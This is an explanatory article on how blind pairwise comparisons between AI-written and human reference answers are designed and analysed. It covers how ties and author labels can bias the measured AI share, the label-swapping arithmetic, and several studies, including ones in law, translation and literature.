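# Blind pairwise comparison of AI answers with human reference answers, and the bias against AI authorship

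## What is compared, and what can sway the choice

In a blind pairwise comparison, a person reads two answers to the same question, without being told who wrote either, and picks the better one. Psychologists have long used choices between pairs to measure judgments, and L. L. Thurstone gave the method a formal theory in 1927. AI researchers adopted it for language models (programs such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that write text on request) because much of the models' writing, such as legal explanations, business reports and advice, has no answer key. When one answer comes from a model and the other from a human, researchers use the share of people who choose the model's answer as a measure of how good the model is.

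Comparing AI answers with human reference answers only works if people choose based on the text itself. Many people have views about AI, and someone who knows or guesses that a machine wrote an answer may judge it more harshly or more favorably for that reason alone.

### From question to choice

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairly clean comparison in contract law tutoring. Sixteen American professors who all teach from the same casebook wrote questions of the kind that first-year students bring to office hours, and the researchers kept 40. Each professor then wrote short answers to some of them. Two of Google's AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, did the same, and NotebookLM had access to the casebook. Neither the professors' answers nor the AI answers referred to any one teacher's lectures or slides.

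Each professor then saw a question with two anonymous answers, chose the one they would rather give to a student, and flagged any answer that seemed likely to mislead. Most professors made between 150 and 200 of these comparisons, and the total across all professors was 2,918.

The human-written answer in such a pair is the *reference answer*, the yardstick for the AI answer. Whoever chooses is the *rater*, a job that an AI model can also do. The *AI share* is the percentage of comparisons in which the rater chooses the AI-written answer, whatever label it carries. Among the law professors it was about 75%. (Some researchers prefer the *preference margin*, the AI share minus the share for the reference answer, in percentage points.)

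The AI share depends on who wrote the reference answers as well as on the AI systems. In the study, the same AI systems had a share of about 49% against the strongest professor's answers and 97% against the weakest professor's. An AI share therefore provides very little information without a description of who wrote the reference answers.

Asking raters to choose between two answers, rather than mark each out of five, removes the effect of a rater's severity, since a harsh rater is harsh on both. With separate marks, one rater might give a three where another gives the same answer a four. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) gives a similar reason for converting scores from 1 to 5 into wins, ties and losses: relative preferences carry less noise than absolute scales. Pairwise comparison also suits fields where a question can have more than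 one correct answer. In a contracts class, two opposite answers can both be good if each argues its side well, and a professor can still judge which one a student should read.

According to *A Comparison of Methods for Evaluating Generative IR* (2024), which deals with search systems that write their own answers, assessors agree with each other more when they judge answers in pairs. But pairwise comparison needs a reference answer, and if the reference is bad, the comparison yields only noise. This is why evaluators put effort into finding competent people to write the reference answers.

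Even where graders agree more often, their agreement is still not very good. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for testing models, from the AI company OpenAI. Professionals from 44 occupations compared AI-made documents, spreadsheets and presentations with the work of human experts. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and two graders agreed 71% of the time.

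### Ties and win rates

The law professors had to pick one answer, however close the two were (a *forced choice*). Every comparison therefore counts for one side, and the two sides' shares add up to 100%.

Other evaluators allow a tie. *RARE* (2026) describes a test in which five doctoral students compared scripts from two versions of an AI system. They were instructed to declare a tie only when they could not distinguish the scripts in overall quality, and a tie gave each version half a point. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which compares the economic value of AI work with the energy it consumes, counts a tie with the human expert as a success for the AI.

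The way ties are counted can change the headline result a good deal. Suppose the AI answer wins 40 of 100 comparisons, loses 40 and ties 20. Its *win rate*, the share of comparisons it wins outright, is 40%. Counting each tie as half a win gives 50%. Counting ties as successes gives 60%, and one could then truthfully report that AI "matches or beats" human experts most of the time. The AI share corresponds to the 40% figure, because a rater who declares a tie has not chosen the AI answer.

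It therefore helps to check whether a study's reported figure includes ties. In the original GDPval results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons, and graders preferred its work outright less often than that. Later models have passed 50%. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes GDPval results, lists the win rate and the wins-plus-ties rate separately.

### One number, several explanations

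In an invented example, 1,000 raters each see one pair of answers correctly labelled "human" and "AI", and 400 choose the AI answer, an AI share of 40%. The obvious explanation is that the AI answer was somewhat worse and the raters judged it fairly. If so, 400 would still choose it without the labels.

But perhaps the two answers were equally good, and 500 raters would have chosen the AI answer without labels. If the word "AI" put off one in five of them, that would also leave 400 who chose it.

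It gets worse. If the label only ever drives raters away from the AI answer, then

labelled AI share = unlabelled AI share × (1 − *d*)

where *d* is the fraction of the AI answer's would-be choosers whom the label puts off. A labelled share of 40% fits an unlabelled share of 40% with *d* = 0, or 50% with *d* = 0.2, or 60% with *d* = 1/3. It even fits an AI answer that 80% of raters would have preferred, if the label scared away half of them. There are two unknowns here and one measurement. More raters won't help: with 100,000 of them the 40% becomes very precise and stays exactly as ambiguous.

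Raters in *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) compared human and AI texts in three kinds of task: rephrasing, summarising and persuading. Without labels, the AI texts' share of preferences was 51%, 55% and 51%, respectively. With correct labels, the human texts' scores rose by 26% to 35%, which works out to an AI share of roughly 35% to 39%. Someone who saw only the labelled results would have concluded that the AI wrote worse.

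*d* also need not describe a typical rater. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of research summaries, cites earlier work in which disclosing AI use lowered readers' ratings on average, though some readers became highly critical and others did not react at all. A *d* of one fifth may mean that a fifth of the raters who would otherwise choose the AI answer reject anything written by a machine, while the rest don't care who wrote it.

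It helps to have a second group of raters read the same two texts with different labels or none. The preference that remains when labels are absent, or when their effects cancel out, is the *content preference*.

### How authorship gets into the choice

Authorship can affect a rater's choice through a label that identifies the author, a suspicion based on the answer's style, or the rater's idea of what the study is meant to find.

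The stated label is the easiest to study, because the experimenter controls it. Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025), in *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI*, took 25 popular questions from Quora and Stack Overflow, such as "Is the earth flat?" and "What is the purpose of life", and paired a human answer to each with answers from four AI models. Of the 846 participants, 445 saw the pairs without labels and 401 saw who or what had written each answer. Participants chose the AI answer 71% of the time without labels and 67% with them, so the label had only a small effect in this study.

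In the *blind arm* of an experiment, raters see nothing about who wrote each answer, while in the *correct-label arm* they see true labels. Some experiments add a *swapped-label arm*, where the AI answer is labeled as human and the human answer as AI. The *label gap* is the AI share in the swapped-label arm minus the AI share in the correct-label arm. This design assumes that raters notice and believe the labels, and a *manipulation check* is a question that tests whether they do.

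A forced choice between labeled answers can't show which label influenced the raters. The AI share falls whether the word "human" makes the reference answer more attractive or the word "AI" makes the other answer less attractive. The first effect may occur, since in research on advertising and campaign copy that MIT Sloan describes, people who learned the source thought more highly of work in which humans had a part. The researchers called this "human favoritism". To separate the two effects, researchers need ratings of single texts, for instance in a *same-text design*, where every rater judges the same text and only the stated author differs.

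Suspicion is harder to control, because raters may still guess who wrote an answer after the labels are removed. The GDPval researchers gave graders unlabelled files and removed model names from the filenames, but the contents still held clues. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, occasionally referred to itself as Grok. Patwardhan and colleagues concede that experts may have been able to tell where a file came from.

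A rater may mark an answer down because they dislike em dashes, which counts as judging content, or because the dashes make them think a machine wrote it, which is bias against AI authorship. An observer can't tell which reason applied.

Raters can also suspect the wrong text. In *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering* (2025), participants guessed the origin of documents that list what a piece of software should do. They said "AI" too often for both human and AI documents, and those who knew AI tools well did not guess significantly better. Suppose raters mark down whichever text they suspect. If their guesses are no better than chance, the penalty hits both answers equally often. This blurs any real difference by pulling the AI share towards 50%, but it doesn't favour the human answer. The penalty falls more on the AI answer only when the guesses beat chance. In careful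 studies, researchers therefore ask raters which text they think the AI wrote, called a *source guess*, and summarise the guesses in a *blinding index*, which runs from 0 for chance to 1 for always right.

Raters who see "AI" and "human" above two answers can also guess that the study is about attitudes to AI. They may then choose the AI answer to appear open-minded, or the human answer because they think the researchers expect it. Psychologists call such cues *demand characteristics*, a term that dates back to Martin Orne's work in 1962. Parshakov and colleagues list this risk among the limitations of their experiment. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) asked people to compare literary passages and kept any mention of AI out of the blind arm's instructions and interface. This removes the most obvious cue and also gives raters less reason to suspect AI authorship.

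It is unclear how much this route matters, and the fear may be exaggerated. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a 2019 test by Mummolo and Peterson, with over 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis outright did not change the measured effects. However, that test predates the current disputes over AI writing, and people may be more eager to make a point about those. To find out who guessed the purpose, researchers can at least ask questions after the ratings, as part of the *debriefing* in which they also disclose any false labels.

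### Who needs the causes apart

A benchmark is meant to measure the quality of the work. If graders recognise a model's habits and mark it down for them, the score partly measures how human the answers look. A company could then raise its model's score just by deleting em dashes.

The bias can also affect how AI models are trained. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between two answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind of answer people choose. Often both answers come from AI and neither is labelled, but raters may still react to how machine-like an answer sounds. If they mark down such answers, the model learns to sound less like a machine without necessarily answering better. Haverals and Martin found that AI raters reacted to authorship labels even more strongly than humans did, and they suggest that models absorbed the bias from people in training,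 partly through this kind of preference data. That explanation is a conjecture, because their experiments measure the bias but don't trace where it came from.

Institutions must also decide whether to use AI answers at all. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews of 124 unpublished research papers with 134 reviews by well-paid human experts, and discussed what journals should do about the result. An AI judge saw every pair in both orders, and a review won only if the judge preferred it both times. Three former journal editors also judged ten pairs each without knowing which review was the AI's. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that the AI reviews won the large majority of comparisons with both kinds of judge. However, the editors made only thirty judgements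 in total.

A journal that wants the more useful review needs a blind comparison of AI and human reviews. Once it starts using AI reviews, it may also need to know how authors respond when they can see which reviews are AI-written. The AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers, so authors knew that an AI had written it.

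## Using labels to separate content from authorship

Researchers separate the quality of an AI answer from the effect of its label by changing the labels and keeping the texts the same. The fullest version of this experiment combines the blind, correct-label and swapped-label arms. Researchers randomly assign each rater to one arm, and all raters judge pairs from the same set.

Each rater normally sees only one labeling condition, because a rater who saw the same pair again with the labels reversed would know that at least one set of labels was false.

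### The arithmetic of three arms

Let *q* be the content preference, here the AI share that the texts alone would produce. Suppose that labels shift choices by *b* percentage points towards whichever answer carries the word "human". With correct labels that is the reference answer, so the AI share drops. With swapped labels it is the AI answer, so the AI share rises by the same amount:

correct-label AI share = *q* − *b*

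swapped-label AI share = *q* + *b*

Adding the two lines cancels *b* and leaves 2*q*. Subtracting the upper line from the lower cancels *q* and leaves 2*b*. So the mean of the two labelled arms gives the content preference, and half the label gap gives the effect of the labels.

Honest labelling accounts for only half of the label gap. If the gap is 14 points, the AI answer loses 7 points when it is labelled honestly and gains the other 7 when it passes for human.

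These two equations with two unknowns always have a solution, so the labelled arms alone can't test whether the simple sum is right. The blind arm can test it, because if labels only add and subtract *b*, blind raters should choose the AI answer about *q* percent of the time.

False labels help separate the effect of what the labels say from the effect of showing labels at all. Parshakov and colleagues, in their experiment with questions from Quora and Stack Overflow, compared only a blind arm with a correct-label arm. Unlike blind raters, labelled raters know that AI is part of the study, and they may read less closely because they can rely on the label. Raters in correct-label and swapped-label arms see the same words and get the same hint about the study's purpose, so any gap between these arms beyond sampling error has to come from which text carries which label. *Human Bias in the Face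 of AI* also included a swap, and its raters still favoured whichever text was labelled as human.

### Queneau against GPT-4

Haverals and Martin ran all three arms with human raters. They used *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one trivial story ninety-nine times. In the story, a man quarrels with another passenger on a crowded bus, and later a friend advises him to add a button to his overcoat. The researchers took 30 versions from Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet, a haiku and one in Cockney. For each, they gave GPT-4 the plainest version of the story and a one-line instruction, such as to rewrite it as science fiction. They edited the outputs only to remove lead-ins such as "here is the rewritten version".

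The study recruited 580 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept 556 after dropping two who ran out of time and 22 who failed attention checks. Each rater compared five pairs and chose the version that better matched a described style, which isn't quite the same as choosing the better piece of writing. The labels were "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4".

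| Arm | Raters | Choices | AI share | 95% interval | Mean time per choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 186 | 930 | 55.3% | 52.1–58.5% | 116 seconds |
| Correct labels | 185 | 925 | 47.8% | 44.6–51.0% | 92 seconds |
| Swapped labels | 185 | 925 | 61.5% | 58.4–64.6% | 89 seconds |

The mean of 47.8 and 61.5 is about 54.7, which is *q*. Half of the 13.7-point gap is about 6.9, which is *b*. The blind arm's result was 55.3%, less than a point from the predicted 54.7%. A study with only the correct-label arm would have reported a draw, perhaps with a slight preference for Queneau, even though raters slightly preferred GPT-4 when judging the texts alone.

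The match between the blind share and the predicted share is somewhat reassuring. Sampling error on the difference is about four points either way, so the check would catch a gross failure of the sum but could easily miss a failure of two or three points. The times in the table are a reason to investigate further. Blind raters took about 25 seconds longer per choice, which suggests that raters who saw labels relied on them in place of some of the reading. Careless reading could pull the labelled arms towards 50%, though there is no sign of that in these shares.

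The bigger weakness is that the human label named an author and a translator. Raters could infer from it that the text came from a published book, as well as that a person wrote it, so some of the 6.9 points may reflect respect for literature. Haverals and Martin asked raters whether they knew the book. Among the 382 who had never come across it, the label gap was 13.4 points, almost the same as in the whole sample, so Queneau's fame probably isn't the explanation. But a name followed by "transl." looks like literature even to someone who has never heard the name, and "written" sounds more respectable than "generated". The researchers tested the plainer labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" only on AI raters, whose gap was 23 points with that wording and 34 with the original.

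### Where the simple sum breaks

A percentage share can't fall below 0 or rise above 100. One of the 30 pairs is "Hesitation", and only one of the 30 blind raters who saw it chose GPT-4's version. Subtracting 6.9 points from that 3.3% would give a negative share.

The usual fix is to work in log-odds. A share *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so a share of 80% has odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are 0 at a share of 50% and have no upper or lower limit. In this version of the model, a label raises or lowers the log-odds by a constant, which multiplies or divides the odds by a constant factor.

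For the Queneau raters, the log-odds of 47.8% and 61.5% are −0.088 and 0.468. Their mean, 0.190, converts back to a content preference of 54.7%, the same as before. Half the gap between the two log-odds is 0.278, so the labels multiply or divide the odds by about 1.32.

The choice of scale therefore matters little in the middle of the range but a lot near the edges. If 95% of raters prefer the AI answer on content, a factor of 1.32 on the odds gives an AI share of 93.5% with correct labels and 96.2% with swapped ones. The gap is under 3 points instead of 14, even though the labels influence raters just as much. So when the AI answer wins nearly every time, a tiny label gap is weak evidence that raters don't care who wrote the answers.

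Log-odds don't help when the effect of the label depends on the text. The most striking case among the Queneau pairs is the lipogram, a text that avoids one letter, here *e*. GPT-4's attempt contained nine *e*s. With correct labels, 12 of 31 raters chose it, but only 6 of 33 did when it was labeled as human, a label gap of −20.5 points. Haverals and Martin suggest that people kept applying a rule they could check. "Tactile", a version full of textures, was at the other extreme, with a gap of +32.9 points.

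Most of these differences between styles could easily be noise, though the lipogram may be a real exception. Each share comes from about 30 people, so chance alone would give thirty such gaps a standard deviation of about 12 points. The actual standard deviation is about 13. Studying the differences between styles would take far more raters per pair.

If *b* varies from pair to pair, the mean of the labelled arms can still recover the average *q*, and half the gap between them can still recover the average *b*. But we can no longer assume that the 6.9 applies to other texts, such as medical advice.

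The error is larger when true and false labels have unequal effects. If false labels are harder to believe, they may raise the AI share by less than true labels lower it. The mean of the labelled arms then differs from *q* by half the gap between the two effects. Relative to the blind arm, the Queneau labels lowered the AI share by 7.5 points and raised it by 6.2, so the error is about 0.65 of a point, which is negligible.

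The effect of a false label could be larger when the text reveals its author. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, recorded the brain activity of 30 people who looked at real and AI-generated faces. Faces with a false label produced a larger P3, a brain response linked to re-evaluating what one sees, than faces without a label. Text may work differently, but a reader who sees the label "human" above an answer full of chatbot mannerisms could plausibly re-evaluate it in a similar way.

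### One text with different stated authors

Many researchers drop the second text and use a same-text design. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a paper about AI-generated art, calls such studies clean because they keep the work fixed and change only the belief about who made it.

*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) tested the effect of author labels on two stories of about 200 words each, both written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each participant read one story, which was attributed to J. Taylor, "an American short fiction writer", attributed to Claude, an AI system, or shown with no author line. They rated it from 1 to 7 for creativity, enjoyment, originality and whether they would recommend it. The average was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. With 254 participants in the analysis, none of these differences is reliable. The gap of 0.20 between the human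 and AI labels has a margin of error of about 0.44, so the true effect could be anything from a small advantage for the AI label to a fairly serious penalty.

Participants noticed the label, since they guessed that the human author had spent about 148 minutes on the story and Claude about 6. But they rated the story only slightly lower, if at all, when it was labeled as Claude's.

A design like this can estimate how a label affects the rating of a text, but it can't estimate *q*. Nobody in the experiment rated a story by a human, so the results can't show whether Claude writes better or worse than people do, and a rating of 4.52 out of 7 means very little without a reference. Mitrevska and colleagues make the same point about labelling studies in general. When all the items come from one source, researchers can estimate the effect of the label but not of the source. They also can't see what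 happens when a label that is true of one kind of text is put on another kind, where it is false. Mitrevska and colleagues therefore crossed source and label, showing real and AI-generated faces each with a human label, an AI label and no label. Researchers can do the same with answers, which is the closest that single ratings come to the three-arm design.

Another limit is that a label's effect can depend on what else raters think they are seeing. Mitrevska and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people human-written Airbnb host profiles and attributed some of them to AI. The attribution lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles, a result Jakesch and colleagues called the Replicant Effect. A pair with one human and one AI label is always a mixture, so label effects measured by rating answers one at a time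 may understate the effect of the same labels in a pairwise comparison.

Researchers can remove the effect of content from a pairwise comparison by showing two copies of the same answer, labeling one "human" and the other "AI", and asking participants to choose. Because the copies are identical, the content preference is 50%, and any departure from that is due to the label. If 43% choose the copy labeled "AI", *b* is 7 points, and calculating it doesn't require a second arm.

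Raters will notice that the two texts are identical. The label is then the only basis for choosing, and they may use it because the form requires an answer. The control could therefore show a strong label effect among people who would barely look at the label in a real comparison. It also makes the purpose of the study fairly obvious.

A less conspicuous variant randomly assigns the labels to two different works from the same source. *Humans versus AI* (Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues, 2023) describes a study by Chiarella and colleagues that used two abstract paintings, both by humans. For each participant, the researchers randomly labelled one "human-created" and the other "AI-created", and people tended to prefer the one with the human label. One painting may well have been better, but random labelling gives it the AI label about half the time, so the difference in quality averages out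 across participants.

### Liking humans or disliking AI

Even a perfect estimate of *b* doesn't show whether raters favour human authors or mark down AI. The distinction doesn't matter for a benchmark, since the swap removes both effects, but it does matter to a company deciding what to disclose. If readers favour human authors and have nothing against AI, hiding the AI label while keeping the human bylines won't reduce the bias.

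A little algebra shows why a pair with both labels visible can't settle it. Say that each answer has some appeal to the rater, who picks the one with more. A human label adds *h* to an answer's appeal and an AI label takes away *a*. With correct labels, the AI answer's lead over the reference answer is

(AI appeal − *a*) − (reference appeal + *h*) = (AI appeal − reference appeal) − (*a* + *h*)

With swapped labels, the sum *a* + *h* is added instead of subtracted. The choice depends only on the difference between the two sides, so *a* and *h* appear only as a sum. Raters with *h* = 2 and *a* = 0 therefore choose exactly as raters with *h* = 0 and *a* = 2 do, in every arm and for every pair, and adding more raters would not help distinguish the two groups.

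Labeling only one of the two answers can separate dislike of AI from liking for humans. Suppose raters prefer the AI answer in 55% of comparisons with no labels and in 48% when both answers are correctly labeled. If the figure is 52% when only the AI answer is labeled and 51% when only the reference answer is, dislike of AI accounts for 3 points and liking for humans for 4, which add up to the 7-point drop with both labels.

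This works only if raters infer nothing from a missing label, but they may. Someone who sees "AI" above one answer and nothing above the other will often conclude that a human wrote the unlabeled one. In earlier research that Mitrevska and colleagues cite, warnings on some items made the items without warnings more credible. Comparing the arms can reveal this problem. If every rater infers the missing label, both one-label arms drop to 48%, and their separate effects add up to 14 points, while showing both labels together produces an effect of 7.

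The two effects may also reinforce each other. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports six experiments with a total of 2,965 people. People devalued art labelled as AI-made, and comparing human-labelled images with AI-labelled ones raised their opinion of human creativity. So *h* may be larger when an AI label is also visible, in which case the two effects have no single pair of values.

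### The "human favoritism" experiment

The other way to separate content from authorship is to have people rate texts one at a time, with a group that sees no label as the baseline. Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, did this with advertising copy for five products, such as an air fryer and an electric bike, and messages for five campaigns, such as one urging people to wash their hands more often. Ten professional writers at the consulting firm Accenture wrote texts of under 100 words, and so did GPT-4. In two mixed versions, a professional could edit GPT-4's draft or GPT-4 could edit a professional's.

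Each of the 1,203 participants rated ten texts, all produced by the same one of four methods. The baseline group was told nothing about humans or AI. A "partially informed" group knew about the four methods but not which one had produced the texts they read, and an "informed" group was told how each text had been produced. Zhang and Gosline used only true labels because they wanted to avoid deception. They criticised an earlier same-text study by Liu and colleagues of consoling emails, all of which humans had written. They argued that such a study measures how people react to human writing presented as AI-assisted, not to AI writing.

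In the baseline group, average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7 was 5.29 for GPT-4's texts and 4.93 for the professionals'. Telling people that a professional had written a text raised its rating by 0.09 (p = 0.003) and the price they would pay for it by about a fifth. Telling people that GPT-4 had written a text lowered its rating by 0.05, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.35). GPT-4's texts still rated higher than the professionals' with the labels, but by a smaller margin.

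Walsh's MIT Sloan article, *Study gauges how people perceive AI-created content*, extends the bonus to all work in which humans were involved. The paper doesn't support that, because only texts that humans had written alone gained significantly. Telling people that a professional had finished GPT-4's draft barely changed their satisfaction.

The experiment doesn't really show favoritism without aversion, because a significant result beside a non-significant one doesn't show that the two differ. The p-value for the AI label implies an effect between about −0.15 and +0.05, a range that includes a penalty as large as the human bonus. The bonus may also be less certain than its p-value suggests. Together, the bonus and its p-value imply a standard error of 0.03, while the baseline comparison between GPT-4 and the professionals, with about as many ratings, implies one of 0.06. GPT-4's campaign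 messages also persuaded people less when they knew the source (4.88 against 5.07, p = 0.03), which is one sign of aversion.

The partially informed group's average satisfaction was 4.80 for the professionals' texts and 5.12 for GPT-4's, both below the baseline, while its ratings of the two mixed versions were close to the baseline. Hearing that AI might be involved may have made people a little harsher on the unmixed texts. If that reflects some dislike of AI, the comparison between the baseline and the informed group isn't designed to detect it. Zhang and Gosline used the partially informed group to rule out the possibility that the bonus came from learning that the writers were top professionals. This group had learned that too and gave no bonus, so they concluded that the bonus came from the writers being human. I don't think that follows, because these participants didn't know whether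 a professional had written the text in front of them. The bonus could still be for expertise, much as the Queneau label told readers both that the writer was human and that he had literary standing.

Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, discusses the experiment alongside others in which AI labels made messages less persuasive, but notes that not all studies find a strong penalty. In one study it describes, people found the same arguments less persuasive under an AI label than under a human label. This again compares one label with the other, so it measures *a* + *h* and is as consistent with favoritism as with aversion. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that effect, and only limited effects beyond accuracy. An AI label could well change how people judge a factual claim without changing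 how they judge an air fryer advert.

The unlabelled baseline may be the weakest part of all these attempts. In the short-story experiment by Todasco and Cesare, stories with no author line had the lowest average. Stories labelled as human-written averaged 0.35 higher, and those labelled as AI-written 0.15 higher. Neither difference is reliable, and it would be odd to conclude that readers favour both labels. Participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how people judge flawed arguments in online comments, overwhelmingly ranked comments with no stated source last. Readers used to seeing an author may treat a blank as a bad sign. Todasco and Cesare point out that they removed the whole author line instead of using a neutral one such as "Author: Anonymous". A neutral line would keep the layout the same in every group, although some readers would wonder why the author's identity was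 hidden.

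## Choosing and preparing the two answers

Swapping the labels can remove the effect of authorship from a comparison, but the result is still a preference between two particular texts. If the human text is poor, an AI answer can win without being good. And if the AI answer has tidy paragraphs while the human one is a hurried line with a typo, raters may recognise the AI answer even without labels.

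Researchers can improve a poor reference answer by finding better writers or giving them more time. Hiding whether a human or an AI wrote each answer is harder, because it takes editing, and many of the clues that reveal the author also affect the answer's quality.

### What a reference answer is worth

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, compared one AI model with two sets of human answers. WebGPT was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that could search the web and cite what it found. Its questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Raters preferred the model's answers to those of paid contractors 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. (Both figures count a tie as half a win.)

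The contractors were a stronger reference than Reddit users. Most had a degree, they had passed a paid trial, and OpenAI paid them by the hour, so they gained nothing by rushing. They spent about 15 minutes on each answer and used the same text browser as the model. On Reddit, many questions get only a few low-effort replies, written for readers who want a simple, original explanation, which wasn't what the raters were judging. Nakano and colleagues consider the 56% more meaningful. The 13-point difference between the two figures doesn't reflect only the gap between the references, because the Reddit comparison also had new raters, shorter instructions and no citations.

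*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, requires any report with a human baseline to state at least how much time people had and what resources they could use. For full credit, the report must also explain how the testers motivated people and how long a typical question took them. People who don't try hard can score below their ability, much as a model can with a bad prompt. A weak human baseline exaggerates a model's danger in a biosecurity test and the quality of its answers in a pairwise comparison.

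### The translation parity dispute

In 2018 Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Bilingual crowd workers scored the translations one sentence at a time. The researchers defined "parity" as no statistically significant difference between the scores for the system and those for the professionals.

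Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, showed the same human and machine translations to professional translators with an average of 13.7 years of experience. When these raters compared single sentences for accuracy, they chose the machine translation 50% of the time and the human one 41%, and rated the rest as ties. That difference is not significant, so on this measure, using expert raters was not enough to refute the claim of human parity. But when they compared whole articles, they chose the machine translation only 37% of the time and the human one 52%.

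In one article, the human translator always gave an app's name as "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" within six sentences. A rater who sees only one of those sentences has little reason to object. The original evaluation cut the articles up, which hid the greater consistency of the human translations.

Human reference translations had problems too. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, ordered a second professional translation from another agency, which also had a native speaker check the English. Raters judging accuracy preferred the first human translation in 64% of article comparisons and the second in 27%. In a sample of 150 sentences, the second translation lost part of the meaning in 62, compared with 22 for the first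 and 34 for the machine translation. The check had apparently made the English smoother by dropping content.

When compared with this second translation, the machine's was preferred for accuracy on whole articles 41% of the time, and it was no longer significantly behind. The rise from 37% is small and could be noise. The direct comparison of the two human versions is much better evidence that "professional translation" describes a reference too loosely.

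The choice of material also mattered. Half of the Chinese sentences in the original test had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler. The machine did about as well as the human translator on those sentences, but did worse on sentences first written in Chinese.

The findings about the machine are out of date, since that system translated each sentence without looking at the others. But one of the causes of poor references that Läubli and colleagues listed in 2020 has become more pressing. Many translators were already correcting machine output instead of translating from scratch, and traces of that output remained in their translations. Today, someone paid to write a reference answer can paste the question into a chatbot. If enough writers do that, the study compares AI answers with lightly edited AI answers, and the share of judgments favouring the AI drifts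 towards 50% for reasons unrelated to human ability.

### Sixteen professors, three minutes an answer

The contract law study by Salinas and colleagues had unusually well-qualified writers. The researchers invited all sixty professors who had taught from the casebook in the previous four years. Sixteen took part, including the three who wrote the casebook, and the paper lists them all as co-authors.

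Each professor answered ten questions that colleagues had submitted. Their instructions were to write the kind of answer they would give in office hours, in three minutes or less and preferably without research or much thought. They knew their answers would be compared with AI answers. They could mark a question as outside their course or report that they had looked something up. They did one or the other for 14 of 153 answers, and excluding those hardly changes the results.

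The AI systems got similar instructions but not the same limits. NotebookLM could consult the casebook, while the professors were supposed to answer from memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model, so it works through a problem before answering, whereas the professors had been asked not to think for long. A three-minute limit also constrains a person typing 90 words much more than it constrains a program.

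In trial runs of the judging, each choice took about 45 seconds, only slightly longer than it takes to read two such answers. The researchers did not ask judges to guess the source of each answer. They warned them that an opening like "This is a great question!" did not show that an AI had written the answer, because many professors had written similar openings.

The 2,918 forced choices include some between two AI answers. The AI share comes only from those between an AI answer and a professor's.

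| | AI systems | Professors |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of wins against the other side | 75.33% | 24.67% |
| Range across individual systems or professors | 74.75–75.92% | 2.96–51.15% |
| Average rate of "harmful" flags | 3.53% | 12.06% |
| Range of that rate | 3.41–3.64% | 1.00–39.75% |

The professors varied much more than the two AI systems, which performed almost identically. Judges flagged one professor's answers as harmful about 40% of the time. A rough calculation suggests that such bad answers don't account for the AI's lead. Even if the AI answer won every comparison in which the judge considered the professor's answer harmful, about 12% of the total, excluding those comparisons would leave the AI share at (75.33 − 12.06) / (100 − 12.06), or about 72%.

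Every professor chose the AI answer at least 56% of the time, so the result does not depend on a few enthusiastic judges. For every type of question, from recalling a case to discussing policy, the professors chose the AI answer between 72% and 78% of the time.

So AI answers clearly beat what these professors write in three minutes. Such a quick answer is a sensible reference for a student who would otherwise get a short reply after class, but a poor one for deciding whether AI explains contract law better than a professor who has prepared an explanation or can adjust it to the student's reactions. The answers were meant for students, but professors chose between them, and the study did not measure what anyone learned.

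### Can writing style explain the win?

The professors may have just liked how the AI answers were written. Salinas and colleagues tested this by trying to predict each choice from the style of the two answers.

They scored every answer on seven features that a program can count without understanding the law: length, structure, ease of reading, confidence of tone, signs of nuanced reasoning, references to legal sources, and teaching devices such as questions to the student. For each pair they subtracted one answer's scores from the other's. They then fitted a logistic regression, in which the differences add up to the log-odds that a judge picks answer A:

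log-odds of choosing A = *β*₁ × (difference in length) + *β*₂ × (difference in structure) + …

Each *β* is a weight that the regression estimates from the judges' choices. Length had the largest weight, 0.634. The researchers measured length on a logarithmic scale, in standard deviations, so an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had about 1.9 times the odds of winning. Teaching devices (−0.371) and ease of reading (−0.262) counted against an answer. The other four weights were close to zero.

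The fitted model uses style alone to predict each AI answer's chance of beating the professor's answer. The researchers sorted the pairs into ten groups by this prediction and compared the predicted and actual win rates in each group. The AI answers won more often than predicted, so the seven features did not fully explain the results. The gap was widest in the group where style favoured the AI answers least.

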